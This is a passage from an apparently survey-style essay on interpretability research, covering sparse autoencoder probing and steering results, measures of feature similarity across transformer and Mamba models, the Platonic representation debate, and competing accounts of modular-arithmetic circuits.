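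Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe on a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

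They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

After these and other negative results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They still saw some use for the method. Its features had quickly revealed, for example, that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But the team no longer expected the method to be a "game-changer", and thought the field had probably put too much effort into it.

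*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for steering the output of two Gemma 2 models. Prompting beat every other method, including sparse autoencoders.

### A circuit of about 100 neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because they thought neurons made circuits too large and hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In one kind of prompt, "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure of a circuit $C$ is how much of the preference remains when the researchers set everything in the chosen set of components outside $C$ to its average value:

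$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score for "have" minus the score for "has", $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all of those components averaged out. If $m$ is 2.7 for the circuit, 3 for $M$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness is 0.9. A companion measure, completeness, is computed with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, and should be close to zero.

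About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, as good as circuits built from dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis because the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neuron activations before that matrix, which do have a privileged basis, made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with dictionary features.

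The sentences came from templates, and the count covers only MLP neurons, with attention still running as usual. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons rarely detect specific two-word phrases, which is a reason not to expect this result everywhere. But neurons need no extra training, so they are an attractive first thing to try on any new architecture with MLPs.

### Replies from defenders

In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that probing doesn't test what sparse autoencoders are supposed to do, since even with a perfect list of a model's concepts, probes that use only a few of them might not generalize much better than ordinary probes. Another commenter added that a linear probe trained on clean labelled examples is in some sense the ideal tool for finding a predefined concept. Marks was content to treat autoencoders as a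 kind of "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that one this large means the dictionary missed the right concept. The autoencoder may have failed to find it, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder would be right and the test misleading.

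In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts, but consider them especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This defence is reasonable and may be the most relevant one for portability, since nobody has a list of what to look for in an unfamiliar network. Autoencoders still need to be compared with baselines for discovery, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover misleading patterns in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

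Marks suggested that dictionary features could also remove an unwanted influence without labelled data that isolate it. For example, researchers had used them to remove gender information from a classifier that relied on it to guess people's occupations from their biographies. Here too, a simpler method, deleting gendered words, later turned out to work well, and Marks agreed that this made the task less impressive as evidence.

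The results on steering have become more favourable. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a direct reply to *AxBench*, reports that autoencoders perform about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when features are properly selected and labelled. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) steered with one reasoning feature and beat the usual difference-of-averages vector on mathematics problems, but only matched it on following instructions. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* also reports better steering than *AxBench* found, but still worse than a plain instruction in the prompt. The choice of feature evidently matters a great deal, and choosing well takes some of the human guidance that an unsupervised method was meant to avoid.

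### Does the method impose its own structure?

The structure in a dictionary can come from the input, the network or the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues' noise control scored near chance, so an autoencoder does not produce interpretable features from just any input. But the random transformers show that much of the structure may come from the text. If so, it would appear in any architecture that processes text, and easy transfer would be weak evidence about the networks themselves.

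Results also depend on the autoencoder's settings. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars, then replaced a layer's activations with reconstructions and counted how often the model still produced valid strings. For a simple English grammar, top-k autoencoders averaged 92% with one way of scaling the vectors and 0.4% with another. In a synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when it could use 20 at a time, and 23.4% when it could use 50. A researcher who applies the method to a new architecture with the old settings could easily mistake the effects of poor settings for a property of the network.

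Vision researchers had met this problem years earlier. In 2019, as Menon and colleagues recount, they proved that infinitely many sets of underlying factors can account for the same data, so which set an autoencoder finds depends on its built-in biases. Language researchers adopted the method from vision before knowledge of its limits had spread to them.

Menon and colleagues also found a feature that responded only to adjectives. They set it to values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model generated text, and the share of adjectives hardly changed. The feature correctly detected adjectives in the input, but they found no sign that the model used it.

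Such tests should leave the autoencoder's own errors out. If $z$ holds the original strengths and $z'$ the edited ones, replacing the activation with $Dz'$ changes the feature and adds the reconstruction error at the same time. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the dictionary contains only "plural" at (1, 0), with strength 2. Removing the feature by the first method gives (0, 0), which also erases whatever the second number represented. The second method gives (0, 1). Even then, an edit that changes the output can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The survey describes a case where patching one direction changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant part of the model.

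## How similar are the features of different networks?

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features. This is awkward to test because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Neuron 12 in a transformer need not correspond to neuron 12 in Mamba, or even to neuron 12 in a second transformer trained from another random seed. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same inputs and look for shared patterns in their activations. They can compare single neurons, whole layers or dictionary features, and how similar the networks appear depends heavily on this choice.

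### Neurons that respond to the same inputs

The simplest measure is the correlation between two neurons. If $v_i$ lists the activations of neuron $i$ in one network over many inputs, and $v_j$ lists those of neuron $j$ in another, the correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. It is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated.

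*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. Some first-layer neurons correlated nearly perfectly with a neuron in another network, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Groups of neurons in different networks also tended to cover the same set of directions without matching one for one. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, leaving one neuron without a match.

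Neuron correlation underestimates similarity when networks divide their features among neurons differently. Suppose one network has "plural" on one neuron and "container" on another, and the two features vary independently and by the same amount. If a second network represents both features but with their directions rotated by 45 degrees, each of its neurons responds to a mixture of the two, and the best correlation between neurons in the two networks falls to 0.71.

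The measure can also overrate similarity, because the best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, corrected for this with what they call excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

$M$ is the set of other models, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons instead of the neurons themselves. If a neuron's correlation averages 0.75 with its best match and 0.20 with its best random mixture, its excess correlation is 0.55.

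Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. These universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as "the previous token contains a comma" or "this is a medical text". The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 small. They chose models with the same architecture and data because these were the most likely to have matching neurons, so matches are probably rarer between different architectures. They also point out that networks can produce the same outputs, follow the same steps or hold the same information even if their individual components don't match.

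The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. In fully independent runs of GPT-2 small, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted 11.3% of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Since the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons, the small effect of zeroing them is surprising enough to need replication.

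### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided matching neurons altogether. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), tests whether two networks agree about which inputs resemble each other. Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold the other network's activations for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

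$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator equals what one gets by computing the dot product of every pair of inputs in each network, multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up. The two networks can therefore have different widths.

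Rotating or doubling all the activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in one direction changes it. For example, if four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a rotated copy scores 1 against the original, while a copy with only the first number doubled scores 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a measure that no reversible linear change could affect would be unable to distinguish any two layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

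CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't identify which features two networks share. It can also be badly misleading. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test that started with two identical sets of activations. Moving the activations for a single input far enough away in one set reduced CKA to almost zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

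Superposition causes a subtler error. Suppose two networks each represent "plural", "container" and "French" in two dimensions, but assign the directions differently:

| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| plural | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| container | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

Networks A and B have identical features, but the CKA between them is 0.53 on three inputs that each express one feature at strength 1. This is because the French feature overlaps with the plural feature in network A but not in network B, so French texts and plurals have similar representations only in network A. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives the general result that linear CKA depends on how the features overlap as well as on which features there are.

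Separating the features before comparing networks should make their similarities easier to detect. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), replacing neurons with the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder typically raised the measured similarity between toy networks and between vision networks. The study used measures that match or predict neurons, not CKA.

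### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. Their main evidence was a comparison of vision and language models. For each captioned photograph, they took the ten nearest photographs according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those photographs. The overlap grew as the models became more capable.

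*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. Two unrelated sets of activations with $d$ dimensions of equal variance, compared on $n$ inputs, have a CKA of roughly $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, and it rises with the width of the models. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high one.

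Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recomputing the score many times. If $c$ is a high percentile of the results and the maximum possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\max(s - c,\,0)}{1 - c}$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, CKA largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. The distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

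Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction can remove a real trend. When researchers calibrate the highest score over many layers, the chance level also depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which varies between models. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

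Koepke and colleagues also found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap in nearest neighbours collapses on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to keeping the number of neighbours fixed, since the ten nearest of 1,000 inputs are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested for agreement on a larger scale, using the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and found convergence there too. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement is local.

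This debate is mainly about comparisons between vision models and language models, which differ in data and training task as well as architecture. Isolating the effect of architecture requires comparing models that differ in little else.

### Matching Pythia's features with Mamba's

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind *DLM-Scope*) came close to this by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models have the same training data, tokenizer and residual stream width (768 numbers), but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

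They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran both models on 1 million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they computed the correlation with every feature $j$ in every layer of Mamba, about 590,000 candidates in all, and kept the highest:

$$\rho_i^{\,P \to M} = \max_j\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^P-\mu_i^P)(v_j^M-\mu_j^M)\big]}{\sigma_i^P\,\sigma_j^M}$$

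The formula is the same as for neurons, with feature strengths in place of neuron activations. The average was 0.681. Wang and colleagues repeated the search, comparing Pythia's features with other sets of features, to see how much of the remaining difference is due to architecture.

| Partner for Pythia's features | What has changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia | Dictionary training | 0.806 |
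| A Pythia trained from another seed | Dictionary training, model training | 0.725 |
| Mamba | Dictionary training, model training, architecture | 0.681 |
| A random dictionary, equally large and sparse | Everything | Below 0.20 |

Two feature dictionaries for the same network score 0.806, where 1 is a perfect match. Retraining the network lowers the score to 0.725, and changing the architecture lowers it only a little further, to 0.681. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the retrained Pythia. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba that scored above 0.95.

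Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match around Mamba's twelfth. Neurons matched much less closely than features. Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, and when Wang and colleagues used the nearest equivalent, the average best correlation was 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance.

The 0.044 is less precise than it looks. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search there had twice as many candidates, which may have raised the score slightly. When Wang and colleagues searched in the other direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, the average was 0.74, higher than between two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easier to match. The averages therefore depend partly on the mix of features in the starting model.

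The pattern held in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the average was 0.792 across architectures and 0.847 between Pythias. Top-k autoencoders gave lower scores but the same ranking. RWKV, which combines ideas from recurrent networks and transformers, matched the other two models less well, with averages from 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the pair and the direction of the search. Wang and colleagues did not compare RWKV with a retrained copy of itself, so the lower scores may come from its architecture or from poorer dictionaries.

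### Why simple features match best

Most of the near-perfect matches were features that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. A pair that responded to the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.830, and a pair that responded to books and other intellectual works had a correlation of 0.355.

Features with the same subject can still have a low correlation, because correlation also compares their strengths. Suppose Pythia and Mamba each have a feature for sadness, and a long text contains two sad words. Pythia's feature has strengths 3 and 1 on those words, Mamba's has 1 and 3, and both are zero everywhere else. The correlation is about (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(3² + 1²) = 0.6, although the features respond to the same words. Features for the token "(" can differ less in this way, since the token is either there or not.

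Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was. Simpler features did match better, both across architectures and between Pythia models. The ratings were rough, though. On 64 features that people also rated, GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variation in the human ratings. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no discernible meaning, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A poorly matched feature might be unique to its model, or it might be an abstract feature whose closest match in the other model weights the examples differently, or just noise from the autoencoder.

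The prevalence of single-token features also casts doubt on the high scores. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders return features of this kind from random transformers too, so two untrained models with the same tokenizer might also have many matching features. The random dictionary in Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that the matches aren't due to chance, but not how many of them depend on what the models learned. Running the same search on untrained copies of Pythia and Mamba would show how many do.

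### A report of 99.98% alignment

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia.

They recorded only whether each feature was active on a token, not how strongly, and measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

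$$J(m,p) = \frac{\text{tokens on which both } m \text{ and } p \text{ are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}$$

Each Mamba feature's score is its highest overlap with any Pythia feature. The score ignores strength, which avoids the problem with the two sadness features, since they would score a perfect 1. But the scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411, and Nagaraj and colleagues counted everything above 0.35 as aligned. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, they share about 519 of them at a score of 0.35, and only about 583 at the study's highest score.

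Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cut-off based on the observed range of scores and that no theory supports it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same data would show 0% alignment.

They also have no estimate of how much overlap would occur by chance. If two unrelated features are active on fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

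For features active on 1% of tokens, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005, and a score of 0.35 would be impressive. But if Pythia's dictionary contains a feature that is active on every token, then $q = 1$ and the overlap equals $p$, the fraction of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. Every Mamba feature would then score at least its own $p$. A Mamba dictionary whose features are active on 35–41% of tokens could produce nearly the whole result without any shared concepts. Such features would be unusually dense for a sparse autoencoder, but Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features are active, so this explanation remains possible.

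Suspiciously, none of the 12,288 features here scored above 0.42. Features for single tokens should have almost identical counterparts, as more than a quarter of Pythia's features did in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

Mamba's dictionary is also smaller, with 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768. This gives each Mamba feature more possible matches and may inflate the scores, as Nagaraj and colleagues note. The size difference also undermines their explanation of the three features that fell below the cut-off. One of these responded to web addresses, hyphens and capitalized foreign words, while its closest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details, but a smaller dictionary could have the same effect, and the hypothesis rests on one pair of features.

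In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether features of different transformers are more similar than expected by chance. They paired features from two models by correlation, then tested whether the dictionary directions of the paired features were arranged similarly, so that features close together in one model were also close together in the other. They repeated the test with many random pairings. The correlation-based pairings scored significantly higher than the random ones in the middle layers of several pairs of models.

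Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or line breaks, and kept only pairs whose most activating tokens shared a word. This raised the scores considerably. Their result therefore concerns features that already match fairly well, and doesn't show what share of all features match that well.

### Similarity that depends on the task

With small networks, researchers can vary the task and the architecture separately. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 study, did this with two-layer transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. It trained each architecture on five artificial tasks, using eight random seeds, and compared the CKA between architectures with the CKA between seeds of the same architecture.

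The two recurrent architectures were consistently more similar to each other than to the transformer. The difference was especially large on a task that required tracking which brackets were still open in nested sequences of two kinds of brackets. An index of convergence was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and only 0.55–0.68 between them and the transformer. Part of the difference may be because the recurrent networks performed substantially better than the transformers under the training procedure used.

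CKA between architectures remained moderate even on tasks where every model performed near chance. This similarity can't come from a shared solution, because none of the models had solved the tasks. It may come from the inputs, which were the same for every model, since strings that look alike could produce similar activations in any network.

In large language models, similarity also depends on the stage of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.875 between models before they settled on an answer, but only 0.274 afterwards.

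Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. If a set of photographs contains dogs and cars, any competent classifier will separate the two, and this alone can produce a high CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that restricting the photographs to dog breeds exposed differences between architectures that the broader set had hidden. The vision models with the highest CKA had the lowest capacity, perhaps because they could represent little beyond the obvious categories.

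CKA can also miss differences between recurrent networks, because it compares activations without regard to how one state leads to the next. Two networks could group the same inputs together but update their memories by different rules. Dynamical similarity analysis compares these rules instead. *Dynamical similarity analysis uniquely captures how computations develop in RNNs* (2024) found that it detected differences relevant to behaviour much more reliably than CKA did. In Mamba models, however, the results suggested that learning a task may not require the recurrent dynamics to change.

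## Does similarity between networks make methods portable?

Researchers sometimes treat similarity between networks as a reason to expect that interpretability methods will carry over. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, write that universality, if true, could provide a theoretical foundation for generalizing interpretability to many kinds of network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, make a similar connection between small models and large ones. Written out, the argument is:

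- Networks trained on the same data converge on the same features and algorithms.
- Interpretability methods succeed by finding these features and algorithms.
- Finding them requires nothing specific to the architecture.
- Therefore, methods that work on one architecture will work on another.

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest a strong version of the convergence claim, in which the way a language model moves information between tokens has a negligible effect on its core semantics because the statistics of language largely determine which concepts it learns. Their own evidence is weak. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba is better, but it matched features, not algorithms. To compare algorithms, researchers need networks small enough to understand completely.

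### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed modulus $p$, here 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task with a larger modulus and found that it used trigonometry. It places each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and then adds the angles:

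$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the formulas give (0.87, 0.5). That point is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for the hours on either side, and −1 for the opposite hour.

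This "clock" algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, which attention can do. To test what happens without attention's multiplication, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one with constant attention weights. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the constant-attention model used a different algorithm, which the paper calls the "pizza".

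The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. (For some pairs it is half the angle plus 180 degrees, but doubling removes the difference.) The network then has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Here 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1 o'clock. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

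The resulting score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of opposite hours, such as 1 and 7, is the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks compensate by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention model with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

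The extra factor also distinguishes the algorithms. In the constant-attention model, the scores for correct answers depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers that blended learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Models with little learned attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and models with a lot of it mostly used the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Many models used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. So networks trained on the same task, with nearly the same architecture, did not converge on one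 algorithm.

### Are clocks and pizzas the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues reply that the networks are similar at a more abstract level. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a calculation with a large modulus to be split into calculations with smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The networks do this more loosely, because each first-layer neuron responds to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency, which only narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that neuron's circle. A few such sets with different frequencies overlap only at the right answer.

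They found these neurons in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. In MLPs with up to four layers, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep perfect accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Recurrent networks may belong to the same family. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar trigonometric algorithm in a recurrent network, and interventions on the network's weights showed that the frequencies matter for accuracy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the architectures all compute the same map, from a pair of points on circles to a single point, but through different intermediate steps.

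Whether the networks converge therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and a method's portability depends on the level at which it works. A Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a neuron's response contains, finds waves in all of these networks, but a method that traces how attention multiplies two numbers applies only to the clocks.

Even the abstract account leaves some differences unexplained. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding learned embeddings or a second layer reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

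### Two readings of the same network

Chughtai and colleagues extended the clock to other kinds of arithmetic, including combining shuffles of five cards. A shuffle followed by another shuffle is again a shuffle, and the network has to name the result out of 120 possibilities. Their proposed algorithm assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each shuffle $a$, in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one shuffle after the other. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, then scores each candidate $c$ by

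$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the simplest choice of matrices, the trace counts the cards that end up in the same place under $c$ as under the two input shuffles. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The algorithm appeared to fit MLPs and transformers trained on seven such tasks. But it can use several basic sets of matrices for each task, and networks that differed only in their random seeds used different ones. Transformers also consistently used fewer sets than MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not specific features and circuits (strong universality).

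Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same MLP architecture on the same card-shuffling task but came to a different conclusion. The network's neurons detect facts such as whether the first card ends up last. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position to the end. The first card ends up last only if the two positions match. The researchers found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a simple case that concerns only whether a shuffle is odd or even.

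A neuron can test for a match by adding two numbers. Suppose the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the second. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to the end, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the card ends up last. If the second moves position 4 to the end instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the card doesn't end up last. There are 25 such facts, one for each card and final position, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

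These two accounts are hard to distinguish by the network's output, because counting how many card positions the candidate gets right gives the same number as the trace. Stander and colleagues therefore argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication supports their account equally well. They also tested a prediction that follows from their account but not from the matrix account. ReLU discards negative sums, so a single neuron misses some mismatches. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should fix this, and it did reduce the network's loss.

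Neither account was complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices permute a small set of learned vectors, which both accounts had missed. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a model that could not be using the card-position algorithm, and got results in the same direction. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation, but results that agree with it are weaker evidence.

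This dispute casts doubt on the idea that methods succeed by finding the network's algorithm. Two capable teams studied the same small network, with access to every possible input, and disagreed about what it computes. If someone finds one algorithm in a transformer and another in Mamba, the difference may come from the analysis rather than the networks.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network's behavior may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Because the network was so small, they could list every circuit in it and test each one.

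The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, an average of about 536 per circuit. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose values changed in step with the algorithm's when they intervened on both the neurons and the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to map them onto neurons.

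As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four functions.

The circuit test was lenient because it checked only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the network fails without it. A stricter test might rule out many of the 85 circuits. But the search that started from algorithms used interventions and still didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why it would disappear.

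If two circuits both let researchers predict and change a model's behavior, either is useful for those purposes. But which circuit a search returns matters when comparing architectures, because the search could return different circuits for two networks that work the same way, or similar circuits for two that don't. A fair comparison would first repeat the search on one network with different settings to see how much the result varies.

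### The same feature, computed out of reach

Even if two networks share a feature, a method that explains how one computes it may not work on the other. For example, a transformer and a state-space model might both have a "plural subject" feature in the residual stream at the last word of "The apples in the box". The transformer might get it from an attention head, and the state-space model from a recurrent state. Sparse autoencoders could find the feature in both, but a method that traces information through attention heads could explain it only in the transformer.

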